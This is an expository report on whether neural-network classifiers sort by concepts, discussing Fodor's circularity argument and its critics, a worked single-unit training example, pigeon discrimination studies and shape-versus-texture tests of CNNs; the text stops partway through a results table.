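# Sorting and Concept Possession in Learned Classifiers: What Internal States Can Show

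## Sorting, extensions and concepts

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs of skin. Engineers now usually build classifiers by training a neural network, a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, rather than by writing rules by hand. They train the network on examples that people have labelled until its answers match the labels. A good match doesn't establish whether the network sorts by means of anything like a concept, or which concept that would be, since several descriptions often fit the same group of inputs. Philosophers have raised both questions about much simpler sorters.

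Iron rusts in wet places but not in dry ones, so a piece of iron divides the places it has been into two kinds. A thermostat that turns the furnace on when the temperature drops to 60 degrees divides the states of a room, and a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things divides what it sees. Each produces a partition, a division of a set into groups that do not overlap and together include every member. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Brandom compares all three with a person who reports that something is red, and grants that each of them classifies, in the sense that it reliably responds in a certain way to a certain kind of stimulus. But in this sense iron also classifies its surroundings by warming or cooling and by shattering or staying whole, as Brandom (2008) notes in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*. He concludes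 that reliable response cannot be what separates thinking from everything else that goes on in the world.

Brandom holds that a person who sorts red things as red differs from the iron, the thermostat and the parrot in knowing what follows from a thing's being red. Greater reliability is unlikely to be what makes the difference. Brandom imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey while dogs and microphones are not, and can apply the label without error, but has no idea what he has found out about the cat. The owner is also awake, so consciousness alone is not enough. Learning is not enough either, because the parrot learned its response, and Brandom holds that a learned label is still only a label. This point bears on neural networks, which learn everything they do.

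In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) thought it reasonable to speak of a thermostat's beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He expected it to be most useful for things whose structure is not well known, such as large neural networks today. But usefulness only loosely constrains what a belief is about. Suppose one engineer credits the thermostat with beliefs about the room and another with beliefs about its own sensor. If someone holds ice against the sensor in a warm room, the first engineer will say the thermostat has a false belief and the second will say it has a true one, but both will correctly predict that the furnace comes on.

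This report uses two labels that are not standard in the literature. Mechanical sorting divides things into groups by reliable response, without representing what the members of a group have in common. Intentional sorting is guided by a concept of what is being sorted. "Intentional" here has its philosophical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains as the power of mental states to be about things, rather than its ordinary sense of "on purpose". A builder who shovels gravel onto a sieve does so on purpose, but the sieve sorts mechanically. Someone who puts away cutlery while thinking about something else may sort intentionally with no purpose in mind beyond clearing the table. Sorting is intentional when an inner state with representational content guides it. The content of a state is what the state is about, and so what would make it correct or mistaken.

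Some cases fall between mere sorting and possessing a concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word "concept" for mental representations that can be recombined in deliberate thought. In its example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but a listener can do this without having a representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thought. A neural network might likewise represent roundness in some modest sense and still lack the concept of a round thing.

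How much more a classifier would need in order to have a concept depends on one's theory of concept possession. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, contrasts minimalist theories, which require an ability to tell things apart and some ability to combine concepts, with intellectualist theories, which also require language and higher cognition. Infants who cannot yet speak could have concepts on a minimalist theory but not on an intellectualist one. Other theories tie possession to inference, or to a grasp of when one has applied the concept correctly. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, holds that to have the concept of a dog is simply to be able to think about dogs as such. If dogs happen to be Granny's favourite animals, a person can think about Granny's favourite animals without thereby showing that he has the concept of a dog.

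### How a classifier learns from examples

Suppose we have eight figures to sort. Each is a triangle or a square, red or blue, and large or small, and every combination occurs once. Psychologists have long used sets of this kind to study how people learn categories. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), and illustrate the design with squares and triangles that are black or white and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight figures, and these reduce to six types of problem if we ignore which property plays which part.

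A network takes numbers as input. Let +1 stand for a triangle and −1 for a square, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and +1 for large and −1 for small. A large red triangle is then (1, 1, 1) and a small blue square is (−1, −1, −1). A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of one layer form a vector, or list of numbers, which is the next layer's input, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. In a classifier of photographs, the network's inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and one layer may have thousands of units.

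The weights usually begin as small random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The training procedure runs the labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels. It then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. It changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

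A network with a single unit can show what can happen. The training set contains only the two red triangles, which the trainer labels "yes", and the two blue squares, which the trainer labels "no". The weight on shape starts at 0.2, the weight on colour at 0.1, and the weight on size and the constant at zero. A red triangle scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which the logistic function converts into a 57% probability of "yes". One round of training with a step size of 1 adds about 0.43 to the weights on shape and colour, raising the probability to 76%. The weight on size stays at zero because each class has one large member and one small one. After a little over two hundred rounds, the weights on shape and colour are about 3.1 and 3.0, and the network gives each of the four training figures its correct label with a probability above 99%.

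A blue triangle, which was not among the training figures, scores 3.1 − 3.0 = 0.1, so the network answers "yes" with a probability of about 52%. A red square scores −0.1, so the network answers "no". The network sorts by shape only because the shape weight started 0.1 higher than the colour weight. Shape and colour agree in all four training figures, so every round adds equal amounts to the two weights and the difference between them never changes. If the two starting weights had been swapped, the loss would have been the same at every step, but the finished network would have sorted by colour.

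Anyone can see this in a single unit by reading its two weights, but not in a network with millions of weights. Researchers who want to know what goes on inside a large network mostly study its activations instead. They look for features, which are patterns in the activations (often directions in the vector space) that they treat as single units of meaning. They train probes, small models that predict a property of the input, such as its colour, from the activations. They also carry out interventions, changing an internal state while the network runs to see what depends on it.

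### Sixteen rules and one extension

The four training figures leave four others unlabelled: the large and the small blue triangle, and the large and the small red square. A two-way rule can put each of these in the "yes" group or leave it out, so 2⁴ = 16 rules agree with the training set, and four of those rules ignore size.

| Rule for "yes" | The two blue triangles | The two red squares |
|---|---|---|
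| triangle | yes | no |
| red | no | yes |
| red triangle | no | no |
| red or a triangle | yes | yes |

The other twelve treat large and small figures differently. One of them is "a triangle, unless it is small and blue", which sounds contrived but fits the training data exactly as well as "triangle" does.

The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes a kind of learning that stops at this point, with a description of every hypothesis that fits the examples. That isn't enough to classify a new figure, because for any one of the unlabelled figures, eight of the sixteen rules give "yes" and eight give "no". Something other than the examples has to favour some rules over others, and researchers call this an inductive bias. A bias may limit which rules a learner can express at all. That limit excludes little here, since a single unit can express fourteen of the sixteen. The two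 it cannot express give "yes" for blue triangles of one size and red squares of the other. Among the fourteen, the starting weights determined which rule the unit learned.

Each new label halves the number of remaining rules, from sixteen to eight, then four, then two, then one. Suppose the trainer labels both blue triangles "yes" and both red squares "no". Only one division of the eight figures then remains, with the four triangles in the "yes" group. In logical terms, the labels have fixed an extension, the set of things to which a predicate or concept applies.

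Picking out these four figures does not fix a description, because "three-angled", "three-sided" and "not square" are each true of exactly these four. Adding a pentagon would distinguish "not square" from the other two, since only "not square" is true of a pentagon. The count of sixteen was a count of extensions, and any number of predicates can share an extension.

### Three grades of coextension

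Two predicates are coextensive when they apply to exactly the same things. The term is of little use without a specified range of cases, because that range determines what sort of evidence could tell the predicates apart.

The weakest grade is coextension in a sample. "Triangle" and "red" are coextensive in the four training figures, but adding one blue triangle would change that. Even in a training set of a million photographs, "contains a cow" and "contains grass" are coextensive if every photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does.

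Some predicates are coextensive in all actual cases. The stock example is "has a heart" and "has a kidney", which Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, shortens to "cordate" and "renate". If the biology is right, every animal with one organ has the other. An animal with a heart and no kidneys is still logically possible, so one can ask how a sorter would treat it. Guigon also mentions predicates that coincide only for a time, as when the red things and the spicy things are the same things until one of them turns brown. For a classifier, this is a case of the weakest grade, since its training data stop at some date.

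"Three-angled" and "three-sided", applied to closed figures with straight sides, are coextensive in all possible cases. Some metaphysicians hold that the two predicates ascribe the same property, and Guigon defends a view of this kind. But he insists on distinguishing a predicate's meaning from the property it ascribes, so even on his view the two predicates differ in meaning, and meanings are closer than properties to what is at issue when one asks about concepts.

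Human thought responds to differences this fine. A 40% chance of succeeding is necessarily a 60% chance of failing, yet people who hear their prospects described the first way are more inclined to believe that things will go well than people who hear them described the second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) counts this effect among the signs that thought can treat necessarily equivalent contents differently. If human thought does this, a theory of concepts must cover more than extensions, even extensions that include every possible case.

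Sorting leaves open two of the five questions about concepts that Khalidi distinguishes: what it takes to have a concept, and what gives a concept its particular content. For a classifier that has learned to pick out triangles, the first becomes whether any concept is at work in it, and the second becomes which concept, if any. Answering one need not answer the other. Suppose two machines sort flat shapes, one by running a feeler round the outline and counting corners, the other by counting straight edges. They have different sorting criteria, in the sense that each uses a property the other ignores, and anyone who opens the cases can see which is which. But there is no more reason to credit either machine with a concept than to credit the thermostat with one. Their output could never distinguish them, since each picks out all the triangles and nothing else. Fodor argues that the same problem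 arises for a sorter that does have concepts, because two different concepts can agree on every possible case.

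## The argument that sorting cannot fix a concept

In 2004 Fodor aimed this argument at concept pragmatism, his name for a view he thought most English-speaking philosophers of mind had held for a hundred years. In its simplest form, the view is that having a concept means having two abilities, sorting and inferring. Someone who has the concept of a tree, for example, can tell trees from other things and infer that a tree is a plant. Some concepts don't involve both abilities. Objects can't be sorted by whether they are "and", so inference has to be enough for the concept of conjunction, but someone who couldn't pick out red things might not have the concept of red. Fodor found the same assumption among psychologists. He quoted Paul Bloom's summary of the field, according to which knowing what a word means involves being able to tell the things it applies to from the things it doesn't.

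Fodor held that having the concept DOG (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) is just being able to think about dogs as such. This reverses the pragmatist order of explanation, because sorting and inferring become things a thinker may do once she has the concept. No particular knowledge or skill is part of having it. A person who could never tell a dog from a wolf might still have DOG if she could wonder whether a dog was following her. Fodor called this view Cartesian. He didn't claim to have proved it, and spent most of the paper arguing that pragmatism cannot be right.

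### From barkers to trilaterals

Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. A woman who has the concept BARKER but not DOG can then separate dogs from everything else as accurately as a dog breeder who has DOG, without a mistake. According to Fodor, which concept their sorting shows depends on the criterion they use, and the two use different criteria.

They would sort differently if they met a dog that never barked and a seal that did. The breeder would keep the silent dog and send the seal away, and the other woman would do the reverse. Neither animal has to exist, since what matters is how each sorter would treat it. Fodor accepts that such counterfactual cases partly distinguish sorting by DOG from sorting by BARKER. A pragmatist can therefore strengthen the requirement so that possible dogs, as well as actual ones, must be sorted correctly.

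Some concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. Fodor's example is TRIANGLE and CLOSED TRILATERAL, the concepts of a three-angled and a three-sided figure. He assumes that a person might have only one of them and sort by it. He adds TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME, and WATER and H₂O. The arithmetical pair is the most convincing, because a three-year-old who can hand over two spoons on request has probably never thought about prime numbers. More such pairs are easy to construct, since adding a necessary truth to a condition never changes what satisfies it. For example, a figure is a triangle in exactly the possible cases in which it is a triangle and seven is a prime number.

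So a sorting requirement doesn't single out TRIANGLE, no matter how many possible cases it covers. Fodor next considers conceptual equivalence, which holds between two concepts when they coincide as a matter of conceptual necessity, not just necessity in general. He doubts that conceptually equivalent concepts are always identical, but grants it for the sake of argument. Sorting then shows possession of TRIANGLE only when the sorter sorts according to TRIANGLE. But nobody can sort according to a concept she doesn't have, so the pragmatist's explanation of what it is to have TRIANGLE relies on a sorter who already has it, which Fodor calls "a very small circle".

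The circle rules out sorting as a definition of having a concept, but it is a less serious problem for sorting as evidence. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without supposing that measles is a rash. If the woman with BARKER sends a silent dog away, we have good reason to think she is not sorting by DOG. Fodor separates the question of what a concept is from the question of how anyone could tell who has it. In another piece from 2004, which Rives (2005) quotes in *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously*, he suggests that we may have to choose between a theory of concepts that is useful for epistemology and one that is useful for understanding how the mind works. People who want to know which concept a classifier uses have an interest in both. If Fodor is right, they can still use new cases as evidence against BARKER, but no new case will ever count against TRILATERAL.

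### Sorting by a symptom

People usually tell that someone else is in pain from behaviour such as wincing, groaning or holding the sore place. Fodor tentatively attributes to Wittgenstein the view that having a concept typically involves knowing criteria for applying it, and that these criteria make it the concept it is. For other people's pains, the criteria would be behavioural. But PAIN seems to be a different concept from BEHAVIOURAL MANIFESTATION OF PAIN, and one seems to need the first to have the second. So a nurse who sorts patients by their groans may show only that she has a concept of groaning.

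Someone who sorts by groans may also have the concept PAIN, and use groans because she takes them to be a sign of pain. Fodor allows for this in a footnote, but points out that it doesn't help the pragmatist, because nobody can take groans as a sign of pain without already having PAIN. Two nurses might listen for the same sounds even if one cares about pain and the other only about noise.

The breeder and the woman with BARKER respond to different properties, so anyone who knew which property each responds to could tell them apart. But the two nurses respond to the same property, so someone who knew exactly what triggers their sorting would still not know whether each nurse is interested in that property itself or in something it indicates. Similarly, a program that flags moles with ragged edges could be detecting ragged edges or using them to detect melanoma, and it might use the same pixels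 in the same way in either case.

### The night-flying bluebird

Fodor has another argument, which does not depend on coextension. Nobody can sort every dog, because some died long ago and left no trace, and others may live too far away for their light to reach us. If having the concept DOG required sorting them all, Fodor remarks, only God would have it. A sorting requirement can therefore cover only good examples in favourable conditions.

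This restriction causes trouble when concepts combine. Fodor invents a bird, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to recognise this bird may be by a song it sings after dark. Someone could be good at spotting both blue things and night-fliers yet have no idea how to spot the bird. She can still think about it as soon as she has the concepts in its description. Minds that have the separate concepts can almost always think with the combined one, and an account of concepts in terms of sorting does not seem to explain why.

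Recanati (2002) states the principle Fodor relies on here: nothing is essential to a concept unless the complex concepts that contain it have it too. A pragmatist can satisfy this principle by requiring sorting only for simple concepts, and saying that to have a complex concept is to have its parts and be able to put them together. Anyone with NIGHT-FLYING BLUEBIRD would then need to be able to sort blue things in daylight, which she can already do if she has BLUE. The bluebird example therefore counts only against pragmatists who require a separate sorting test for every complex concept. Requiring sorting only for simple concepts does not answer the circularity argument, which applies to any simple concept that has a necessarily coextensive rival.

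### What the sorter has in mind

Fodor says that a sorter's treatment of counterfactual cases depends on what she "has in mind", and admits that this phrase is hard to explain. In his fourteenth footnote, he says he thinks having a criterion in mind involves having a representation of it that plays "the right kind" of causal role in determining the sorting. He adds that readers can accept the argument without accepting this, and that a pragmatist might prefer to treat having something in mind as another disposition to behave. The footnote may matter more than the argument for the study of machines, because on Fodor's reading the difference between two sorters with identical output depends partly on what happens inside them.

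On Fodor's reading, a sorter can fail to sort by a representation in several ways. Size determines what falls through a sieve, but nothing in the sieve represents size. A person sorting figures by shape may think about their colours the whole time, but her representation of colour has no effect on the sorting. A representation may also have the wrong kind of effect. Suppose the thought of triangles makes a man so nervous that his hand slips and drops each one into the left-hand tray. His representation of triangles causes the sorting, but he isn't sorting by it. Fodor doesn't say what the right kind of causal role is.

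Researchers can test whether an internal state of a neural network plays a causal role in sorting by intervening on that state. It is harder to establish what the state represents. In the eight-figure example, the input +1 stood for a triangle because somebody chose to read it that way, and the computation would have been the same if it had stood for a three-sided figure. Suppose an engineer finds a unit that is active for all triangles and nothing else, and the network can no longer sort when she silences it. The unit clearly has a causal role, but a unit that represented three-sided figures would have had the same activations and the same effect on the labels.

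She could also examine earlier units in the network. If the unit depended on those that respond to corners, and still worked normally when she silenced those that respond to straight edges, she would have some reason to connect it with angles rather than sides. This reason isn't conclusive, because the network might use corners only as a sign that a figure has three sides, just as one of the nurses uses groans as a sign of pain. So footnote 14 turns part of the question about concepts into a question about internal states, but leaves open what those states are about.

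### Sorting as one condition among several

Some of Fodor's critics think he asked too much of sorting. Erenfryd (2021), in *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, sets out the argument as numbered premises and objects to the premise that sorting helps explain concept possession only if it is enough to identify the concept. A pragmatist can instead say that sorting is necessary for possessing a concept, but that something else identifies the concept. Similarly, staying afloat is necessary for swimming, even though corks also stay afloat and cannot swim.

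For Erenfryd, the something else is what follows from applying a concept. He describes a learner who starts with no concepts and merely makes noises, which other people correct. Eventually she makes the right sounds in the right circumstances, moves from one to another as competent speakers do, and can offer one in support of another when challenged. Erenfryd holds that at that point she acquires the concepts and the ability to infer with them together. She never needed an earlier concept to sort by, so the account is not circular.

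This reply answers the charge of circularity well, but Erenfryd grants that Fodor may be right that sorting, considered only by its extension, does not distinguish one concept from another. That concession matters most for a classifier, because the reply doesn't help someone who has only the classifier's labels. The reply also relies heavily on inference, and Fodor objects to this. If everything a person infers about triangles belongs to her concept, then hardly any two people share it, since everybody has some eccentric belief. If only some of the inferences belong to it, the pragmatist needs a principled way to choose them, and Fodor thinks that nobody has found one. For example, if the inference from "it has three angles" to "it has three sides" belongs to TRIANGLE, then nobody can have TRIANGLE without being ready to think about sides, and TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL are closer than Fodor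 supposed. If it doesn't belong, the pragmatist has to explain why.

In *Individuating Concepts*, Chrisley (1996) answers an earlier version of the argument, which Fodor published in 1994 against behaviourists who want to describe concept possession entirely in terms of behaviour. Fodor argued that sorting triangles and sorting trilaterals look the same, so the behaviourist has to explain how they differ, and can do so only by mentioning what the sorter is disposed to infer, which is mental. Chrisley replies that a behaviourist need not promise to reduce everything to non-mental terms, and that the difference might lie in linguistic behaviour anyway.

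Language seems to help when the sorters are people. Two sorters asked why they put a figure in the left-hand tray may give different answers, one saying "three corners" and the other "three sides". But these answers help only because we already know what the words mean. If the sorters spoke an unknown language in which one word applied to all cornered figures and another to all figures with straight sides, we'd have to work out from their use of those words which concept each one expressed, and some of the old difficulty would return. Most image classifiers have no words except their labels, and the label "triangle" gets its meaning from the people who wrote it.

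In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark (2004) appeal to action in general, not just sorting. They object that Fodor's theory leaves room for a pure reflector, a creature that thinks and never acts, whereas for creatures that evolved naturally "thinking is always and everywhere about doing". Action can reveal differences that sorting misses. Two people who put the same wooden figures in the same tray may behave differently when asked to make the figures safe for a baby, if one thinks at once of blunting the corners and the other has to look for the sharp parts. But a person who has both concepts can do whatever either one calls for, and every action on a triangle is also an action on a trilateral. Differences in action therefore give only clues about which concept someone is using on an occasion. The point about evolved creatures also doesn't carry over directly to a classifier, which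 did not evolve and whose only action may be to output a score.

### Harmless and vicious circles

Christopher Peacocke, whose account of concepts was Fodor's main example of pragmatism, had recognized the danger of circularity. In a passage that Fodor quotes, Peacocke says that an account of having a concept must not mention that concept as part of what the thinker believes or wants, because it would then assume what it was supposed to explain. He tries to follow this rule in his account of conjunction. To have the concept, a thinker must find it "primitively compelling" to infer a conjunction from its two claims and each claim from the conjunction, and must find these inferences compelling because of their form.

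Fodor replies that a thinker might make all the right transitions for the wrong reason, such as a reflex or a rare disease. The clause about form has to exclude such cases, and Fodor argues that it cannot do so without making the account circular again. If "form" means logical form, recognising it already requires the concept of conjunction. If it means the arrangement of symbols, it does not explain why the thinker accepts the inferences as valid, since they are valid because of what "and" means. He objects to sorting on the same ground, that right answers do not show what guided them.

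Replying to Fodor's paper, the philosopher Georges Rey thought there was an easy solution that Fodor himself had helped create. A computer can treat a symbol as conjunction because of how it processes the symbol, without first understanding it. On a computational account, a thinker has the concept when some inner symbol plays this role, so the account need not mention her grasp of conjunction. A symbol that plays the role only because of a disease is still a problem, though a defender can answer that the symbol must play its role throughout the thinker's reasoning, not just in one kind of inference.

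Something similar might work for concepts that apply to what we perceive. Verdejo (2013), in *The Rationalist Reply to Fodor's Analyticity and Circularity Challenge*, notes that Peacocke explains concepts such as RED and SQUARE by how thinkers move from perceptual states to judgments. Following this pattern, someone would have TRIANGLE if she was ready to judge that a figure falls under the concept whenever she saw it as having three corners, and TRILATERAL if she did the same whenever she saw it as having three sides. The account is not circular as long as she can see corners without already having TRIANGLE. But it needs perceptual states with contents of their own, so that seeing something as three-cornered differs from seeing it as three-sided. Applying it to a classifier would require finding such states in the early layers and explaining what makes them about corners.

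Verdejo's own reply begins by noting that many circles are harmless. Economists define a country's gross domestic product as everything the country produces, but they can equally calculate it from everything people spend or everything they earn. Each of the three can explain the others, and nobody considers this a flaw in economics. Verdejo calls such a circle theoretical. A circle is vicious, or "explanatory", when an explanation presupposes the very thing it is meant to explain. Verdejo treats the sorting argument as one instance of Fodor's general charge of circularity, and denies that the charge holds against an account based on what a rational thinker would accept.

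That account relies on a test named after the logician Gottlob Frege. Two concepts C and D are different if a rational person can accept a thought containing C while rejecting or doubting an otherwise identical thought containing D. For example, a person who knows which planet shines in the evening can doubt that it is the planet that shines in the morning, so the concepts of the evening star and the morning star differ, although both are concepts of Venus. By the same test, TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL would be different concepts if, say, a child who has counted a figure's corners could sensibly wonder how many sides it has. Verdejo then identifies a concept's content with all the thoughts containing it that a rational person who has the concept would be in a position to accept.

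The words "who has the concept" seem to make the account circular again, since having a concept is what it sets out to explain. Verdejo answers that there are many ways to have a concept, and that these words refer only to the fully rational way. This probably wouldn't satisfy Fodor, because someone who has TRIANGLE rationally still has TRIANGLE. But Frege's test is useful even if it doesn't yield a definition, because it can distinguish necessarily coextensive concepts, which no amount of sorting can do. The test relies on acceptance and doubt, and a system that only assigns labels to pictures provides neither.

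### The same objection to Fodor's own theory

Rey also charged that Fodor's own theory of what gives a concept its content is open to the same objections Fodor raises against sorting. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, describes that theory as claiming both that lawlike relations between mind and world make up the whole of a concept's content and that the concepts we express in single words have no internal structure. Very roughly, a symbol in the head means *dog* because dogs reliably cause it. But every possible triangle is also a trilateral, so if triangles reliably cause a symbol, trilaterals do too, and it is hard to see what law could connect the symbol with one and not the other.

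Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, finds a related gap concerning symbols. Horses may cause a thinker to produce the string "horse" and sometimes the string "cow". Where one string has several causes, Fodor answers that the link between "horse" and cows depends on the link between "horse" and horses, and not the other way round. Mariano argues that this answer assumes that "horse" is the string to look at, and that nothing in the causal laws picks it out. A causal theorist therefore has trouble both when two properties are linked to one symbol and when two symbols are linked to one property. Fodor's pair may involve both problems, since its two symbols may be linked to two properties or to one.

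McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that being able to think about dogs as such is itself an ability, so Fodor has replaced one view of concepts as abilities with another. Someone with a paralysing injury still has legs although she cannot walk, and someone with damage to the parts of the brain used in thinking might likewise still have her concepts stored away. McGinn also argues that if "think" means thinking with concepts, Fodor's account uses what it was supposed to explain, and if it covers everything an animal can have in mind, thinking about dogs isn't enough for having DOG. McGinn prefers to say that a concept is a representation that can combine with others and that makes the ability to think possible. This is close to footnote 14, where Fodor also starts from a representation and what it does.

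None of these objections shows that sorting can fix a concept. If Fodor's theory has the same defect as the theory he attacked, both are defective. But the objections do show that finding a representation inside a sorter and identifying its cause is not enough to distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL.

### One content with two representations

Fodor's argument requires a real difference between TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, but they need not differ in content. On a coarse-grained view associated with Robert Stalnaker, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. A figure is a triangle in exactly the situations in which it is a closed trilateral, so the belief that it is one has the same content as the belief that it is the other. A child who accepts that a figure is a triangle but hesitates over whether it is a trilateral has two representations of that content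 and has not yet connected them.

The view relies on an often blurred distinction between a concept as a representation, something like a word in the head, and a concept as what the representation expresses. Rives points out that "John believes that it's raining" can describe the state John is in or what he believes, and that philosophers who call concepts the constituents of thoughts may mean thoughts in either sense. Rives reports two examples from Rey that show the difference. One person might represent cities with an inner predicate like "is a city" and another with one like "is a metropolis", and they would still share the concept CITY. And two people might use the same mental image of bustling boulevards, one to think about cities and the other about pollution.

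The coarse-grained view has trouble accounting for mathematical learning. All the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible situation, so they all have the same content, and a student who learns a new theorem learns no new content. Defenders answer that she learns something about her representations, for instance that a certain sentence expresses a truth. They can likewise say that people who react differently to a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure are responding to the form of the information. Critics think this reclassifies too much of what we ordinarily call thought as facts about notation.

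Fodor came close to this position. In 2004 he was inclined to think that meaning is reference, and Verdejo reports that by 2008 he treated concepts with the same reference as differing in syntax, meaning their form as inner symbols. If being a triangle and being a closed trilateral are one property, as some metaphysicians hold, then on this view TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL have the same meaning but are still two concepts, because Fodor takes concepts to be representations. His argument would then succeed against sorting as an account of which representation a person has, but it would be much weaker against sorting as an account of content, because any two contents that differ on a coarse-grained view apply differently to some possible case.

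Even on the coarse-grained view, the cases a sorter sorts determine which content it has only if it has some, and a sieve has none. If a network does represent the figures it sorts, this view makes it easier to answer whether the network uses TRIANGLE or TRILATERAL. The question is then about the form of an internal state, such as whether the network builds it from states that register corners or from states that register edges. Someone who thinks the two concepts differ in content could make the same discovery, but would then have to argue that how a network builds a state determines what the state is about.

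## Evidence from how a sorter handles new cases

Most rival descriptions of a classifier fit the same training examples but, unlike TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, differ on some other inputs, as BARKER and DOG differ on a silent dog. An experimenter can therefore train a sorter on examples in which two properties always go together, then test it on examples that have only one of them. The single unit in the eight-figure example, for instance, output "yes" for a blue triangle, so it could not have been sorting by colour alone.

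Psychologists have tested animals on new cases for decades, since a pigeon can't explain its choices any more than an image classifier can.

### Pigeons and unfamiliar pictures

In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph had people in it. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later reported that the birds learned this rapidly and well, and that they responded differently to the two kinds of photograph even on first seeing them. A bird that had only memorised which pictures brought food could not have sorted new ones better than chance. But the birds could still have been using something that tends to accompany people in photographs, such as the colours of clothing.

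Pigeons can learn to tell Monets from Picassos. In *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995) trained pigeons on colour slides, then showed them paintings by both artists that had not appeared in training. The eight birds (Rozdzenski 2018, *Picasso, Monet And Pigeons*) sorted the new paintings too, though less accurately than the old ones (Beaks and Bones, *Pigeons can recognize a Picasso*). Birds trained to respond to Monet also responded more to other Impressionists, and birds trained to respond to Picasso responded more to other Cubists.

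The birds' transfer to other painters doesn't show what a pigeon sees in a Picasso, which is the question Vokey and Tangen ask in *Learning an Artist's Style*. Impressionist paintings might share soft edges or a range of colours that a bird could use without any idea of a style. Honeybees can also tell Monet from Picasso, according to *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013). In *Discrimination of painting style and quality* (2011), Watanabe pointed out that birds sometimes sort as people do while using different cues, with pigeons relying more on small local elements and people more on the overall arrangement. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features.

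In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained four pigeons to sort magnified slides of human breast tissue as benign or malignant. Each bird trained on 24 slides, half of each kind, and got food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons. Accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in 24 new slides and gave food for either answer to these, so that the birds could not learn the correct answers during the test. The pigeons were right on 87% of the familiar slides and 85% of the new ones.

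The malignant slides tended to be darker and to have more contrast, so the birds might have been sorting by brightness. To check, the researchers recoloured the slides in a single purplish hue, evened out the brightness and contrast as well as they could, and trained four other pigeons on the result. These birds also learned the task and did better than chance on new slides, but clearly worse than the birds trained with colour. So colour and brightness helped, but the pigeons could still sort by the structure or texture of the tissue. The benign slide they found hardest was densely packed with cells, and one of the malignant slides they got wrong had rather few. Perhaps they were relying on how crowded the cells looked, though two slides are weak evidence.

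A harder task shows why the new slides mattered. Levenson and colleagues spent 80 days training four pigeons to tell benign from malignant masses in mammograms, and two of the birds reached about 80% accuracy. On new mammograms, the four birds averaged 50% correct on the first day and 44% over the next four days. They still got more than 70% of the familiar ones right, because they had memorised the pictures. Judged by training accuracy alone, the best of these birds would have seemed nearly as good at mammograms as the birds trained on tissue slides were at those.

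Success on the new tissue slides shows that the birds had found some property that the malignant slides share and the benign ones mostly lack. That property may not separate malignant from benign slides made elsewhere, because all the slides came from one medical centre, which had stained them in the same way. Even a bird that responded to exactly what a pathologist looks for would be in the position of the nurse who listens for groans, since it may take crowded cells only as a sign of food, while the pathologist takes them as a sign of cancer.

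### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test of this kind for image classifiers uses images whose shape and texture conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In such photographs, a cat's outline nearly always comes with a cat's fur. The researchers separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as cats with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, and asked people and networks to assign each image to one of 16 categories.

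Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a common baseline network, did so 22.1% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. They also tested networks that could use only small patches of an image. With patches nine pixels wide, such a network had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Apparently, a network can sort ordinary ImageNet pictures quite well without using the shape of anything large.

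For some years many researchers considered it settled that these networks sort by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so there was more texture than shape to respond to. The borrowed "texture" often included colours and bits of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

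Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted overall shape by cutting pictures into nine squares and shuffling them, and disrupted local shape as well by using 36 squares. In other tests, they smoothed away fine texture with a filter or removed the colour. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each sorter kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

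| Sorter | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
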